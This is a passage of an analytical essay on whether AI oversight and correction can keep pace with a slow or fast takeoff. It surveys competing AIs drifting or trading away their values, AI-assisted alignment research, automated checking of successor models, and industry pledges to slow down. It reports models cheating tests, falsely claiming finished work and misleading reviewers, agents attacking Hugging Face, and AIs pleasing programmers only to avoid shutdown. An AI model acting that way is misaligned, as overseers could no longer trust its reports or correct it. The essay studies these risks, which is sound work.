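Sotala and Yampolskiy think any plan to integrate AIs into human law and markets requires a soft takeoff. But they think AIs would eventually become too powerful for people to police, so some of the enforcers would have to be AGIs with reliable values. A slow takeoff gives developers time to build such AGIs, but they still have to find out how to make the values reliable.

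### Competition among AIs

Sotala and Yampolskiy also report an argument that a soft takeoff could be just as bad as a hard one, because it would allow many AIs to compete, and those least burdened by goals such as respecting human values might win. The values of the AI population as a whole could then change even if no individual AI's values changed.

Suppose 1% of AIs ignore some human value and, as a result, multiply 10% faster per generation than the rest. They become the majority after 49 generations, which is 16 years at four months per generation. After ten generations they are still only 2.6% of the population, so an advantage this small would hardly matter in a short takeoff. With a 50% advantage, they would become the majority after 12 generations, or four years.

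One reply is that people currently decide which AIs reproduce. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom a reader quotes in a discussion of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), compares AIs to dogs. Dogs are mostly friendly because breeders choose friendly ones, and developers likewise want models that cooperate and don't harm users. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AIs are domesticated.

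But AI developers face competition too. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that let AI make faster decisions. Developers would then have a commercial reason to build AIs that need less supervision, unless customers or regulators penalised them for it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more optimistic reply in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. He pointed out that human values themselves came from fierce competition. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, anger at cheats, and eventually rules against stealing and killing. He thinks competing AIs might develop something similar if:

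- they have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them;
- they can gain from trade;
- they meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved;
- they can communicate well;
- cheating is possible, so they need values that discourage it;
- they can't calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they rely on general rules.

A slow takeoff helps with the first of these conditions but does little for the others. Millidge himself lists ways AIs might fail to meet them. For instance, they might merge, or read one another's minds so well that deception becomes impossible. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AIs to inspect one another's minds because it would help them keep order, but Millidge thinks it might also remove the need for many of the values people would recognise as human.

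Readers of the talk raised the more serious difficulty that AIs might develop trust, reputation and even affection among themselves without extending any of it to people. One commenter compared such AIs to corporations, which can keep agreements and protect their reputations but nobody values for their own sake. Competition could therefore preserve cooperation among AIs and still leave people worse off.

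### AIs that change their goals to win trust

Competition could also lead an AI to change its own values deliberately. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI would usually do this only if it cared how others treated it, they could at least partly see the change, and it expected the change to advance its present goals.

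One of their examples shows how a series of such bargains can go wrong. An AI that wants paper clips and an AI that wants thumbtacks both adopt the goal of making both, so that each can trust the other. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they adopt its own goal, which is to make thumbtacks and get rid of paper clips. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks gained by avoiding war are worth more than the lost paper clips. The first AI now works against its original goal, although each change looked like an improvement at the time.

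Miller and colleagues think a careful AI would guard against this. When it first changed its goals, it would also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that was worse by its original goal. But they are less hopeful about extremely competitive conditions, in which all AIs have the same technology and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each AI would then have to devote more and more of its goals to influencing the others, until they all had nearly the same goals. The AIs could agree to limit how far they changed their goals, but one might cheat by making a change that only one neighbour could see.

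An AI that quickly became far stronger than all others would not need to win their trust, so it would have no reason to change its goals for that purpose. In a slow takeoff with many similar AIs, each AI has that reason. Having comparable peers therefore makes correction easier but also adds a source of drift.

This pressure might favour human values for a while. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that starts to care about its programmers' wishes because they would otherwise switch it off. As people lost the ability to switch AIs off, AIs would gain less from pleasing people and more from pleasing one another. All this is theory about perfectly rational agents. Developers, rather than the models themselves, choose how today's models are trained, which gives developers some control over which bargains an AI can make.

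### A takeoff that speeds up late

A takeoff that has been slow for years could become fast because of a hardware breakthrough, as Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest. It could also become fast because human work no longer limits its speed. They note that halving the human share of the work at most doubles the speed, but that reducing it from half to 1% could speed up development enormously.

Suppose the human share of the work falls by ten percentage points a year, and AI does its own share almost instantly. Development is twice as fast as at the start after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, human work stops limiting the speed. The pace of the first five years would therefore be a very poor guide to the danger.

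Developers could still use the slow years to build tests and alarms, and governments could use them to agree on emergency powers. However, these measures would suit the pace of AI progress when people designed them. If progress then sped up, a regulator used to having a month to investigate might find that a month was far too long.

People might avoid some of the surprise by tracking how much of the work still needs them. In this example that share falls steadily from the first year, long before the speed becomes alarming. Tracking it would give no warning of a hardware breakthrough.

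### AIs that people depend on

Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that a soft takeoff may leave many AIs spread throughout the economy, which would make a later takeoff harder to contain. Critch (2021) gives an example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, in which companies that adopt software to automate management outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and they also sell people plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they cause harm.

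By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are bad for them, they already rely on the companies for basic needs. In one version of the story, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

The story depends on the companies having the wrong objectives. An automated company that really served its owners would also work and trade as fast as it could, but it wouldn't use up the water and farmland they needed to live. If most of the companies were like this, people could shut down a faulty one and buy from the others.

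The best reply to the worry about containment is that having many AIs makes it easier to do without any one of them, even though it makes removing them all harder. A slow takeoff also gives people time to keep alternatives running and to replace faulty AIs gradually. But replacing an AI doesn't help if its replacement has the same fault.

### When the whole community drifts

If every AI in a community loses the same values in each generation, they will still agree with one another, and an AI looking for an outlier among its peers will find none. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* makes a similar point about groups of identical agents. If they all fail in the same way, each confidently reaches the same conclusion, and anyone monitoring them may take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

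A mild form of shared drift may already have occurred. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like an emotionally volatile and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of later models' training data. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Companies usually train their public models to avoid this, so correction seems to have worked fairly well. But a slight shift in all models' standards of fairness might not be as easy to notice as Sydney was.

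Kulveit and colleagues mainly discuss a different kind of drift, in which each AI does what its users ask but society as a whole stops serving people. They argue that the economy serves people's interests largely because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of their influence over the economy, even if no AI disobeyed anyone.

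If a government taxed AI companies to support everyone else, it would depend less on its citizens, while they would rely on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to answer to taxpayers. Supporting people this way would make it more important, and perhaps harder, to keep the government acting in their interests.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of failure as the result of many agents, with no single agent causing a single defining event. Critch compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking, and that person soon rejoins them. Similarly, if someone corrected or shut down one company's AI, competition would probably push the others in the same direction as before. He thinks this could happen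 at any takeoff speed, and that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align individual AIs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects people to organise and resist in response to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before the most advanced AI arrives. Bank customers can act on expectations in a similar way, ruining a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail.

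A slow takeoff would give this kind of opposition more time to form. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they fear that governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is only one possibility. But a backlash could target the wrong systems or turn into a wider conflict, so it wouldn't necessarily correct the system whose values had drifted.

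### Hanson on changing values

Hanson doubts that changing values are a problem specific to AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that training an AI tells us little about what it will want once it is much more powerful. Hanson replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. People's values have always changed across generations, and he expects culture to keep changing them fairly quickly.

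Some people had told him that AI is different because it might change faster. He replied that he wasn't sure why clock time should matter more than the number of events the creatures involved live through. He also doubted that people can influence AIs only at the beginning, because there might be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

Calendar time does matter if people are to do the correcting. Human generations overlap for decades, during which parents can teach their children, argue with them and sometimes learn from them. If AIs changed as much in a month as humans do over a generation, people would have no comparable chance to influence them. A slow takeoff is more likely to provide the long period of influence that Hanson hopes for.

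A commenter in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* notes that his comparison also assumes AIs start out fairly similar to people, and adds that earlier humans wouldn't endorse how later values drifted. People can have good reason to resist a change even if it is normal.

But Hanson's argument raises an awkward question about a slow takeoff. If it lasted 20 years, people's values would change too, partly under the influence of the AIs they talked to every day. They might then approve of AIs that would have horrified them at the start, and it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something or had drifted along with the AIs.

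### If the values are right from the start

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a hard takeoff could be less disruptive than a soft one. Takeoff speed measures how quickly AI becomes more intelligent, not how quickly the world changes. A more intelligent AI would understand more and act more skilfully, so if its values were right and its goals were stable, it could introduce changes more carefully than a less capable AI.

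Sarma acknowledges that his argument depends on this assumption, but the assumption removes the problem of drift. An AI whose values are right and never change doesn't need correction at any speed. Suppose an AI's designers are 90% confident that its values will stay the same. A hard takeoff might be better if they are right, but by their own estimate there is a 10% chance that they are wrong, and people would then have little or no time to discover the mistake.

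A good outcome doesn't require a slow takeoff, because the system's values might never go wrong. But if people have to notice a problem and work out what to do, the takeoff must be slow compared with the time they need. Automatic stops and peer AIs might be able to correct a system in a faster takeoff if they acted before it became too strong for them.

Two of Critch's examples about war suggest that a slow takeoff isn't sufficient either. In the first, two countries have systems that retaliate automatically, and a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. A slower war would give people more chances to make peace. But he also imagines a slower war in which both sides reluctantly keep building deadlier robots until nobody is left, even though they have years in which to stop.

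## Can correction be made to keep pace with capability?

People can help correction keep pace with capability by speeding up correction or slowing down improvement. AI might help with the first, because a system that accelerates capability research can presumably accelerate safety research too.

### AI for AI safety

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI that is already safe enough to use helps people get better at making new systems safe, judging how dangerous they are, and holding back development when necessary. People can then safely use more capable AI, which can do more of this work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop, or at least restrain it.

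If AI made capability research ten times as fast while safety research stayed at human speed, one year would bring ten years' worth of capability progress at the old rate, but only one year's worth of safety progress. Carlsmith thinks such an imbalance would probably be disastrous if alignment is hard and nobody holds development back. He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, but AI could also fix software flaws before a rogue system exploits them, watch for such systems, and help rivals negotiate and verify agreements.

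Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to improve safety enormously but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A pause at that point would achieve more than an earlier one, because AI could do much of the work. But the sweet spot may not exist, or it may be too short to use. If it covered three doublings of capability, it would last a year at four months per doubling, but only three weeks at one week per doubling. He also accepts that people have good reason to distrust a plan to race ahead and brake at the last moment. Practising restraint early might make it easier later.

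He takes three objections most seriously:

- People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad.
- AI that seeks power may sabotage safety work while doing other work well.
- AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over.

Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say the plan has its steps in the wrong order, because people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on its help. Carlsmith replies that it would be foolish to give up on such a powerful tool without first seriously trying to use it. That seems right for tasks where people can check the results, but it doesn't answer the objection for tasks where they can't.

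A commenter on the essay argued that developers differ both in how capable their AI is and in how well they can keep it safe, so one developer's success doesn't protect people from another's failure.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of the safety loop. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI researchers and gave each team of five one fault to fix in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

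Each AI researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received its scores on three to five tests. It could then read the other researchers' results and try again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 70% scored a quarter. The overall score was zero unless the model improved on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

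For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour in most of the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30, covering seven of the faults. The AI researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the AI researchers' results.

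The comparison strongly favored the AI, because the people couldn't see how their idea performed and revise it, whereas the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Some of that method's advantage must be luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best would appear about five points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

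Another of their experiments is closer to correction between generations. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training.

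Sixty hours would fit into even a one-week generation. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so we don't know whether a much weaker AI could do the same. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is what a self-improving system would go through.

The approach needs a test for each fault, so it can't target undiscovered faults. The tests must also be quick. If five AI researchers share 150 attempts, each makes about 30 in a row. For a fault that appeared only during three days of independent work, that would take at least 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

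### Can a product of the loop check its successor?

If AI were used in this way at every generation, each system would help to approve the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which people and the current AI estimate the chance that the next AI is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new AI, which then helps to assess its successor.

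Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but much harder to judge what good behaviour in a test implies about behaviour elsewhere. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. An AI that learns from their approval will tend to produce work they approve of, so the remaining errors will be the ones they are least likely to notice.

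AI may also make mistakes that people don't expect. In one example, an AI doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is in a test. Scientists usually find errors by repeating and extending one another's work, but developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment.

People can also easily become overconfident when several studies agree. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and three studies examine it. Each study always clears a safe model and wrongly clears a misaligned one 20% of the time. All three clear the new model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to 0.2%. If they share a flaw and always make the same mistakes, it falls only to 4.8%. Assuming independence in the second case would understate the risk by a factor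 of 24, even though each study's stated accuracy is correct. AI researchers that share the same trained parameters are especially likely to share flaws.

Current models don't always report their work honestly either. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time, according to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

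Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI researcher submitted the same model again in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. However, Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so any cheating it doesn't recognise would be missing from the count.

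A checker from the same loop can still be useful when something outside the loop determines whether it is right, as the hidden tests did for Chen and colleagues. Developers could also keep an early model unchanged and compare each generation with it, much as Sahoo and colleagues' drift index compares each answer with the first. Small changes would then add up in the comparison instead of resetting the baseline each time. But an old model may not understand what a far more capable one is doing. Nobody has a comparable outside standard for judging whether a new system is safe overall, so AI checkers from the loop deserve the least trust on that question, which is the most important one.

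### Goertzel and Pitt's remedies

If checking can't become fast enough, improvement has to slow down. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be relatively slow, and the consultation with people and other AIs that they proposed might help with that. They note that such contact is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", which confines an AI to a closed environment with little outside contact. They thought an AI that changed itself in isolation was more likely to develop unpredictably.

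Contact with others doesn't always keep an AI's values from drifting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face became more willing to break the rules through contact with one another. Involving people who can refuse a change seems more valuable than contact in itself.

Goertzel and Pitt also considered an "AGI Nanny", an AI of at least human intelligence with the power to watch and police the world but no desire to modify itself radically or reproduce. It would forcibly prevent anyone from building much more advanced AI until people understood how to do so safely, and then give up its power.

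They saw no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but they asked how such a system could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. The system might also be no easier to build than a rapidly self-improving AI, so a cautious team could end up racing a hasty one that used the same code. The plan is also weak as a remedy for drift because it deliberately creates one system that nobody else can overpower. If that system's values were wrong, its peers would be as unable to stop it as they would be in a hard takeoff. Avoiding radical self-modification wouldn't entirely prevent drift either, since the system's concepts could change as it learned.

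Their last proposal was to start serious work on AGI early. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas take longer to develop now than they would in ten years. An early start should therefore make progress more gradual and leave time for ethical theory to develop alongside the systems.

The obvious objection is that an early start also brings advanced AI sooner. Suppose the takeoff would take eight years of work with today's tools, and better tools double the speed of work every five years. Starting now or in ten years gives these results:

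| Start | Length of takeoff | Years from now until it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.4 years | 5.4 |
| In ten years | 1.8 years | 11.8 |

An early start gives people three times as long to adjust during the takeoff, but less than half as long to prepare in total. Whether that is better depends on how much people can learn before the systems exist. Goertzel and Pitt expected theory to need major revision as evidence came in, which favours starting early. A late start leaves more time for laws, secure computers and international agreements, which may take years to arrange whatever the systems turn out to be like.

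The calculation also assumes that AI work doesn't affect how quickly the tools improve. But successful AI attracts money for chips and helps people write software, so an early start can bring forward the fast period it was meant to avoid. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that progress that begins gradually won't necessarily stay gradual.

### How much review a lead can buy

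A developer that reviews every generation before building the next loses time to a rival that doesn't. Suppose both take G days to build a generation, the leader is L days ahead, and it spends R days on each review. After n generations, the leader has spent n(G + R) days. The rival reaches the same point after L + nG days. They are level when:

n = L / R

A lead of 120 days with 30-day reviews therefore buys four reviewed generations. G cancels out, so the number is the same at any pace, but the time those generations last is not:

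| Days to build a generation | Reviewed generations before the rival catches up | Days until then | Share of the leader's time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 600 | 20% |
| 30 | 4 | 240 | 50% |
| 7 | 4 | 148 | 81% |

If capability doubles with each generation, four generations make the leader's AI 16 times as capable. Ten generations would make it about a thousand times as capable, but the leader would have to finish each review in 12 days. With three-day reviews, the leader could review 40 generations in the same time.

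The formula applies only if the leader stops building during a review. If it started on the next generation immediately, a 30-day review would not delay it as long as each generation took at least 30 days to build. But it would be using an unreviewed system to help build the next one, and might have to throw the work away.

The formula also assumes that reviews find nothing to fix. A single correction that took 84 days, like the response to the Medicare breach, would use up 70% of the lead. But a rival that trains on the outputs of the leader's models may slow down if the leader holds those models back, which would give the leader more time unless the rival stole the models.

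An agreement changes the answer because the leader loses ground only when it spends longer on reviews than its rival does. If the rival spends r days on each review, then n = L / (R − r):

| Rival's average review | Reviewed generations before it catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 15 days | 8 |
| 20 days | 12 |
| 30 days | No limit |

Even a badly kept agreement would double the number of generations the leader could review, because a rival that promised 30-day reviews but secretly skipped half of them would still average 15 days of review per generation. An agreement also helps if it leaves out a distant competitor. If every developer less than 210 days behind the leader did the same reviews and one 210 days behind did none, the leader could review seven generations instead of four. To keep reviewing indefinitely, it would need that developer to join too.

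### Pledges to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, although progress "will still seem fast". He was worried by the recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could take lasting control of large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

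Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. Suppose those levels are ten doublings away, and capability doubles every four months. Adding one to two years would mean slowing to one doubling every 5.2 to 6.4 months. That slowdown is modest compared with a halt, but it would have to be sustained while AI was speeding up development.

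He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
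3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also supported Amodei, but he later said that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can prevent misuse, but it doesn't slow self-improvement if the developer keeps using the model for research. The Indian Express notes that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased.

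Outside review can take months. METR spent 11 weeks assessing the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, while Anthropic went on training new ones. It published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July date. At that speed, one review would take up almost all of a 120-day lead.

METR wasn't deciding whether each new model could go ahead, and evaluators already working inside the company should be quicker. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said in November that METR's assessment was separate from the promised evaluators, though he thought it showed why they were a good idea. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a company was doing its reviews, but they couldn't make it wait unless the company or a government gave them that power.

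In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic already does voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents five elements as a minimum and opposes any broad federal override of other AI laws. Amodei also explains how good practices spread without laws. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in it.

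Mowshowitz likes this way of spreading good practices but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He also argues that the company encourages others to speed up, as well as to be more responsible, by competing to build the most capable AI. He thinks it could set an example just as well from second place. In the review formula, a company that fell behind would have no lead to use, so it would depend entirely on others following its example.

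Some people want to go further than Amodei. Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano also wants developers to slow down now, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if they build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

Governments have made voluntary commitments too. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord. The United States had also announced a continuing dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for sharing information about AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help trace incidents to their source faster, but it doesn't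 slow development in either country.

### Reasons to refuse

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with the call for a slowdown. Worrying about losing a race is reasonable if a rival would use the time to overtake. It is a weaker reason to refuse an agreement that slows the rival equally, or a review short enough to preserve most of the lead.

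Others distrust the people proposing the slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A limit on everyone's progress could protect the leader's position, whatever the leader's motives. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, though it doesn't justify letting the race continue.

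Goertzel and Pitt had a more general reason to expect bans to fail. They predicted that once AGI looked achievable, some countries would go ahead for the economic benefits while others were still negotiating. Secret AI work would be harder to detect than nuclear tests, and if only careful countries obeyed a ban, careless ones could build the first AGI. They also doubted that a law could distinguish dangerous research from ordinary software. Their argument is stronger against a complete ban than against reviews at a few large companies, where evaluators are already inside and partial compliance still gains time.

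China is harder to include. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants tighter restrictions on its access to advanced chips and stronger measures to stop its developers from stealing American models or training on their outputs. These measures could lengthen the lead that allows time for reviews, but they also give China a reason to refuse to slow down. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.
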